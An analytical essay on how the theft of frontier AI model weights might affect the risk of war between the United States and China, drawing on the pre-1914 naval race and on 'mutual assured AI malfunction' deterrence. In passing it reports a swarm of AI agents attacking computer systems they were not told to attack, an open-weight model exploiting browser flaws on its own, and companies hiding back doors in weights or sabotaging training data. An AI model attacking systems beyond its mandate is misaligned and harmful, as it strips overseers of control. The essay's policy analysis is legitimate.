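There are confirmed leaks of less capable models. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Both leaks came from people who had permission to have the weights.

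Thieves have also targeted information that a model's weights don't contain. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI chips and the supercomputers built from them. Such files could help a rival progress faster for years, if it had the factories to use them.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, remains the best-known study of how a theft might happen. It describes 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building, and proposes five levels of security. Only the highest level is meant to withstand the most capable states when theft is a top priority for them. The study concludes that companies would need far more investment, and probably government help, to reach that level.

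In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security with its model Claude Opus 4, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At ten megabits a second, for example, a terabyte would take more than nine days to get out, which gives the defenders time to notice. But Anthropic said at the time that these protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that targeted it specifically, the thieves most relevant to a contest between great powers.

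### One weapon or a new electricity

The battleship comparison treats AI as a single weapon, which fits best for cyberattacks. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model worked out the weaknesses from the fixes and broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about 1,000 dollars each, without human help. It needed only a modest amount of computing power, with no industry behind it. It failed against Chrome, though the researchers think a stronger model might succeed.

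A stolen model could therefore be dangerous within days. The best American models are also well ahead in cyber. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, probably had the highest cyber ability of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Someone who stole one of those closed models would gain more in cyber than in most other fields. But the leader has the same model and can use it to find and fix weaknesses first.

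Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam, electricity and the computer, and that people who treat it as a weapon misunderstand it. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere and depends on changes in other technologies for its full benefits. They write that owning a dynamo does not count as electrification. Industry had dynamos in the 1870s, but the full gains in manufacturing came only in the 1920s, after factories had replaced one central engine with a motor for each machine.

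Their main example is Russia before the First World War. Russia's forces were early users of electric mines and jammed enemy radio in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign suppliers for important parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones. The Germans learned Russian marching orders from intercepted radio messages and took about 100,000 prisoners.

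Russia was poorer than Britain in many ways, so Ding and Dafoe check their explanation against submarines, a narrower technology that appeared in the same period. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, with eighteen boats before the war and some designs as good as any abroad. They conclude that the electrical industry mattered more than general backwardness. This is only one comparison between two countries, and Russia also needed German engines for its submarines, but the conclusion fits the naval race, in which Germany could match British battleships because it had Krupp, Siemens and Zeiss.

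Other scholars expect general-purpose technologies to narrow military gaps. Daniel Drezner argues that these technologies spread quickly because private companies develop them and the fixed costs are low. Michael Horowitz described a future in which commercial AI reaches armies around the world fast enough to erode any early lead, though he also warned that compute might be too expensive for most countries. The short lag of the open-weight models is evidence that AI spreads quickly, but China's shortage of chips supports Horowitz's warning.

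Ding and Dafoe expected AI's transformation to be slow. They calculated that if AI followed electricity's timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, though they allowed that countries may be adopting new technologies faster than before. That timetable now looks too slow for at least some uses. According to Bogaart and colleagues, biologists already report using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools, and the Firefox attacks did not depend on reorganising an industry.

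Ding and Dafoe think the hardest thing for a backward country to supply is a broad base of skilled engineers. Unlike a dynamo, which could not train electricians, a stolen AI model would provide part of that missing workforce, because it can write software, explain how to adapt itself to a new task and do some of the engineers' work.

A country that stole a model would still need chips to run it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power, and this argument becomes stronger if models can replace more and more skilled labour. The number of engineers a country can call on would then depend increasingly on how many copies of a model it can run, and the United States leads there by about seven to one.

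## Whether a leaked AI model would raise the risk of war

If a Chinese agency copied the best American model, the United States would still have about seven times as much AI computing power as China, but its lead in models would vanish for a few months, perhaps without anyone in Washington noticing. A narrower gap could make war more likely in five ways. The leader might attack to keep its advantage, misjudge how far ahead it still was, or take greater risks to regain its lead. Hostility might deepen and draw in allies, and the challenger might grow bolder. The naval race offers some evidence on all five, although Russia's army did more than any of them to cause the war of 1914.

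### Attacking first

Britain could have destroyed the German fleet in 1904, and Fisher talked about it, but ministers expected to stay ahead and left the Germans alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two later attacks that were considered but never carried out: the United States thought seriously about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

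A fleet takes years to build, which gives a worried rival time to strike. When an AI model is stolen, much of the shift in power has already happened by the time the victim finds out. Britain was able to seize the Danish fleet in 1807, but a raid could not recover every copy of a stolen model.

In the bargaining model that Schub started from, the declining state fights because it expects its rival's chances of winning a war to improve. Once a theft has had its full effect, those chances stop improving, so the leader gains nothing by fighting.

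The leader might still expect the stolen model to speed up the thief's research and so shift the balance further. The leader would then have a motive to attack the thief's data centres, because the thief cannot easily replace its chips.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that an AI race would lead to war. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is still theoretical, and politicians tend to dismiss it as science fiction. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and his co-authors point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI systems rapidly building better ones. A single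 stolen model would be much weaker grounds for war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the attacks to come from whichever country is behind, and think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They argue that one country's bid for superintelligence endangers the others, because that country may be able to dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have reason to wreck the project before it succeeds.

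Rival governments could begin by spying on the developers. They could then turn to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that the finished model performs poorly, much as the Stuxnet worm secretly damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. They could escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to missile strikes, and finally to a wider conflict. The defender could put its data centres underground, but they would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no government will dare to seek a monopoly on advanced AI, since each knows its rivals could respond in these ways. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

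They do not expect this balance to last without upkeep. They say governments should state in advance how they would respond to particular acts, build large data centres away from cities, and let inspectors distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary consumer service.

Several critics doubt that the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and that missile strikes would mean attacking a nuclear power. The sceptics they cite include Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote the reply "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed changes that he thinks the scheme needs to deter anyone.

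Suppose a country gains G if its bid for dominance succeeds and loses L if rivals wreck the project, and that sabotage works with probability q. The threat of sabotage deters the bid only if the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, so qL > (1 − q)G, or q > G/(G + L). If G is ten times L, sabotage has to work at least 91 per cent of the time.

Secrecy makes deterrence harder still. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives saboteurs cover, and Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage. But a victim that blames a software bug doesn't learn that continuing is dangerous. There is also no obvious moment to act, because AI research advances by small steps and the same chips can serve customers one day and train a new model the next.

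Theft of a model's weights would complicate the scheme further. Hendrycks and colleagues put it on the same rung of their escalation ladder as covert sabotage. An intruder who can copy a model may also be able to alter it, so a company that finds an intrusion may not know whether the model was copied or altered. Its government could then mistake spying for an attack.

### Why a theft is harder to judge than a fleet

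Dawson could stand on the ice at Danzig in 1909 and watch men building a battleship. The Admiralty still got its forecast badly wrong, even though battleships were hundreds of feet long. The weights of a leading model fit on a pocket-sized disk, so a rival's copy would probably be harder to detect.

Rendall and colleagues warn that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, and both sides could expect to win.

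A theft and the belief in a theft can come apart in either direction:

| | The leader believes in a theft | The leader does not |
|---|---|---|
| A theft happened | It knows its lead has shrunk, but perhaps not by how much | It overrates its lead, and only the thief knows better |
| No theft happened | It arms against an imaginary gain, as Britain did in 1909 | It judges its lead correctly, as far as theft is concerned |

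False alarms could be common even with good detectors. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the chance of a theft in a given year is 10 per cent. The company's monitoring catches half of all thefts and has a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a year without one. The chance of an alarm is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 14 per cent, of which real thefts account for 5 percentage points. Only about 36 per cent of alarms would therefore be real. If the monitoring caught nine thefts in ten with the same rate of false alarms, half of the alarms would still be false. With the weaker monitoring, there would also be about a 6 per cent chance that somebody had taken the model in a year without an alarm.

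Watching the rival does not settle whether it stole a model either. If a Chinese company suddenly released a much better model, it might have stolen the weights, distilled an American model or done good research. If an intelligence agency kept a stolen model for its own use, there would be no release to notice.

The scare of 1909 also had a natural end, since by 1912 anyone could see that Germany did not have seventeen dreadnoughts. Suspicion that a model had been stolen could last for years, because not seeing a copy would not prove that none existed.

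### What the American–Chinese talks cover

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says the talks are for exchanging views on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese and American texts side by side. They are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Neither wording mentions stolen or leaked models. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

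On 10 November, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping them under human control. He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the talks should next take up what developers must do before releasing a system, but his suggestion also left out theft.

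The channel could help with accidents, since a country that loses control of an AI system has reason to warn others. It would help much less with theft, because the thief will not report it and the victim would have to tell its main suspect how much it knew. A Chinese denial would not settle the matter, since China would deny a true accusation too. When Grey doubted German assurances in 1909, he could at least propose that attachés exchange facts about ships, which each side could check in the yards. A country's denial that it holds a secret copy of a file is harder to check.

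### Racing harder

Britain's eight dreadnoughts of 1909 and its later policy of building two ships for each German one were expensive, but haste did not make the ships much more dangerous to Britain itself. Even if Churchill's gamble on the 15-inch gun had failed, the worst result would have been some bad ships. Writers on AI, by contrast, fear that haste could lead to a disaster well beyond the country responsible.

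Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for a slowdown for this reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that progress had accelerated sharply since the summer because AI was increasingly building its successors. An incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack also alarmed him. He thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of development, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

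But Amodei does not want to give up the American lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as saying that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In November he repeated, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wanted Washington to seek co-operation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

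On this reasoning, American companies with a three-month lead could delay three months for safety work without falling behind, but the theft of their best model would leave them no time. This leaves out the American lead in chips. A thief with a seventh of the chips would probably fall behind again within months, so the United States would have less need to rush than people might conclude from the headlines.

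The plan drew criticism from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected to slowing down at all and shared Trump's view that whoever wins in AI wins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asked why the industry should police itself. He noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

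Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he finds the argument about China incomplete. A country may be ahead in scientific models and behind in robots or factories, and a one-month lead on a test may make no difference on a battlefield. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese government. He adds that a very large American lead might look to Beijing like "a closing window" and could tempt it to move against Taiwan or sabotage American projects first.

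Rendall and colleagues go further and argue that the race itself is the main danger. The United States might lose the race, the race might start a war, or both countries might lose control of what they build. They see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, and think American talk of a race could persuade it to start. They also doubt the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that the United States could later use a healthy lead to work on safety. That would work only if China did nothing while it fell behind and the American government cared enough about safety to use its lead that way.

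Hendrycks and colleagues explain how fear of defeat could lead officials to accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of AI. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. If two countries each took an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. If one country had stolen the other's model, the risks would not be independent, because both copies would have the same hidden flaws. But the thief might also remove the safeguards, and the world's safety would then depend on the less careful of the two owners.

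This is probably the most serious of the five dangers, because it can arise without anyone wanting a war. A false alarm would also create it, since a company that wrongly believed a rival had its model would feel the same pressure to hurry.

### Hostility and allies

The race damaged relations between Britain and Germany, and the German navy bill of 1912 led to an arrangement that tied Britain more closely to France. But Germany was building its fleet legally and published its plans as laws, so the British could dislike the plans without feeling that anything had been stolen from them. A stolen AI model would give the victim a grievance even if the theft barely changed the balance of power.

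It is uncertain how much that would matter. Governments spy on each other constantly, and China's theft of American stealth designs did not lead to anything like a war. But a theft now would add to an already quite bitter quarrel. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that, shortly before an international technology conference in November, Washington ordered civilian agencies to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from their systems.

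The reaction to a leak could do more harm than the leak itself. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. Driving them out after a theft would send talent abroad, possibly to China. It would also cut personal ties that make it easier to co-operate on safety.

Taiwan is the closest parallel to the 1912 arrangement, since its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. If the United States and China had the same model, chips would be the main remaining US advantage, and Taiwan would matter more to both countries. Rendall and colleagues already expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

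### A bolder challenger

Tirpitz expected a large fleet to let Germany stand up to Britain. The record does not show that Germany grew bolder as it built more ships. Germany gave way over Morocco in 1906 and settled for less than it wanted there in 1911, when it had several dreadnoughts in service. In 1914 it risked war with Britain even though its fleet was clearly weaker.

Amodei fears that China could use a lead in AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard replies that drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and trained units. That is a good objection to judging power by test scores, but it is less reassuring about China, which has plenty of factories and might lack only the model. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave a country unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The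 political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such systems.

Stealing a model would at most let China match American models, and only for a while. The American armed forces would have the same model and more chips to run it on. China might also hesitate to put the stolen model into weapons, for fear of discovering a back door in wartime. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could encourage this fear by announcing, truthfully or not, that they had hidden back doors in their weights.

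Cyberattacks are the exception, because a stolen model could be useful within days and the attacker could hope to stay anonymous. A battleship that raided a port would have been easy to identify. If a leak made China bolder, it would probably be in launching cyberattacks that fell short of war but might be hard to keep from escalating into one.

### Could a leak calm the rivalry?

A leak might also remove a reason to fight. If Beijing fears an imminent American monopoly on capable AI, having a copy of the American model would make that fear less urgent. Hendrycks and colleagues do not recommend letting China steal models, but they think protecting models from a superpower is unrealistic and say that trying would raise the risk of sabotage. They would rather the two countries compete in making chips and drones than try to monopolize capable AI.

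Deterrence by sabotage might even work better after a theft. If each side had the other's best model, it would have less to gain from a bid for dominance. If G fell to twice L, sabotage would have to succeed 67 per cent of the time to deter a bid, instead of 91 per cent.

Some nuclear history supports this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises work by Boudreaux and colleagues on two attempts to control nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

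But mutual vulnerability makes a rivalry more stable only if both sides know about it. If China secretly stole a model, it might feel reassured while the United States kept acting as though it had a comfortable lead. Discovery of the theft could quickly undo the benefit. The reassurance would also fade as the stolen model became outdated, unless China kept stealing newer ones. Hatz cites a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, because each can hope to win by cutting corners. Anglo-German relations also improved after Britain had secured its naval lead, though other things were changing at the same time.

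It also matters who gets the weights. If somebody posted them online, both governments would know, which would avoid the problem of secrecy. But terrorists would have them too, and nobody could take them back. Hendrycks and colleagues consider that worse than theft by a rival superpower.

### Arguing from history

Most writers who look for precedents for AI turn to nuclear weapons, and Hatz reviewed 43 works that do so. Critics of the comparison object that a bomb is a single kind of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They also point out that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies build much of it, that experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and that it is changing quickly in directions that are hard to predict. The same objections apply to comparing AI with battleships. Hatz finds that scholars mostly agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an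 arms race, although it may include one in military uses.

She nevertheless defends the comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that an analogy can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed, or make people take an ambitious proposal seriously. If a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, finding out why is also useful. The physicists' attempts at secrecy are an example. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that AI companies should not put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because even with wartime security the main ideas would leak and rivals would be too close behind to leave much time.

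This defence supports lessons about how something happens better than predictions about how it will end. The scare of 1909 shows how accurate reports can produce a false forecast, and that could happen again whether or not AI resembles a battleship. It is much riskier to argue that a narrowing gap leads to war because one did before 1914. People remember the naval race partly because a war followed it, and seldom mention that the United States overtook Britain without one. The choice of precedent can determine the conclusion, since the atomic bomb suggests deterrence, electricity suggests slow change and the dreadnought suggests war.
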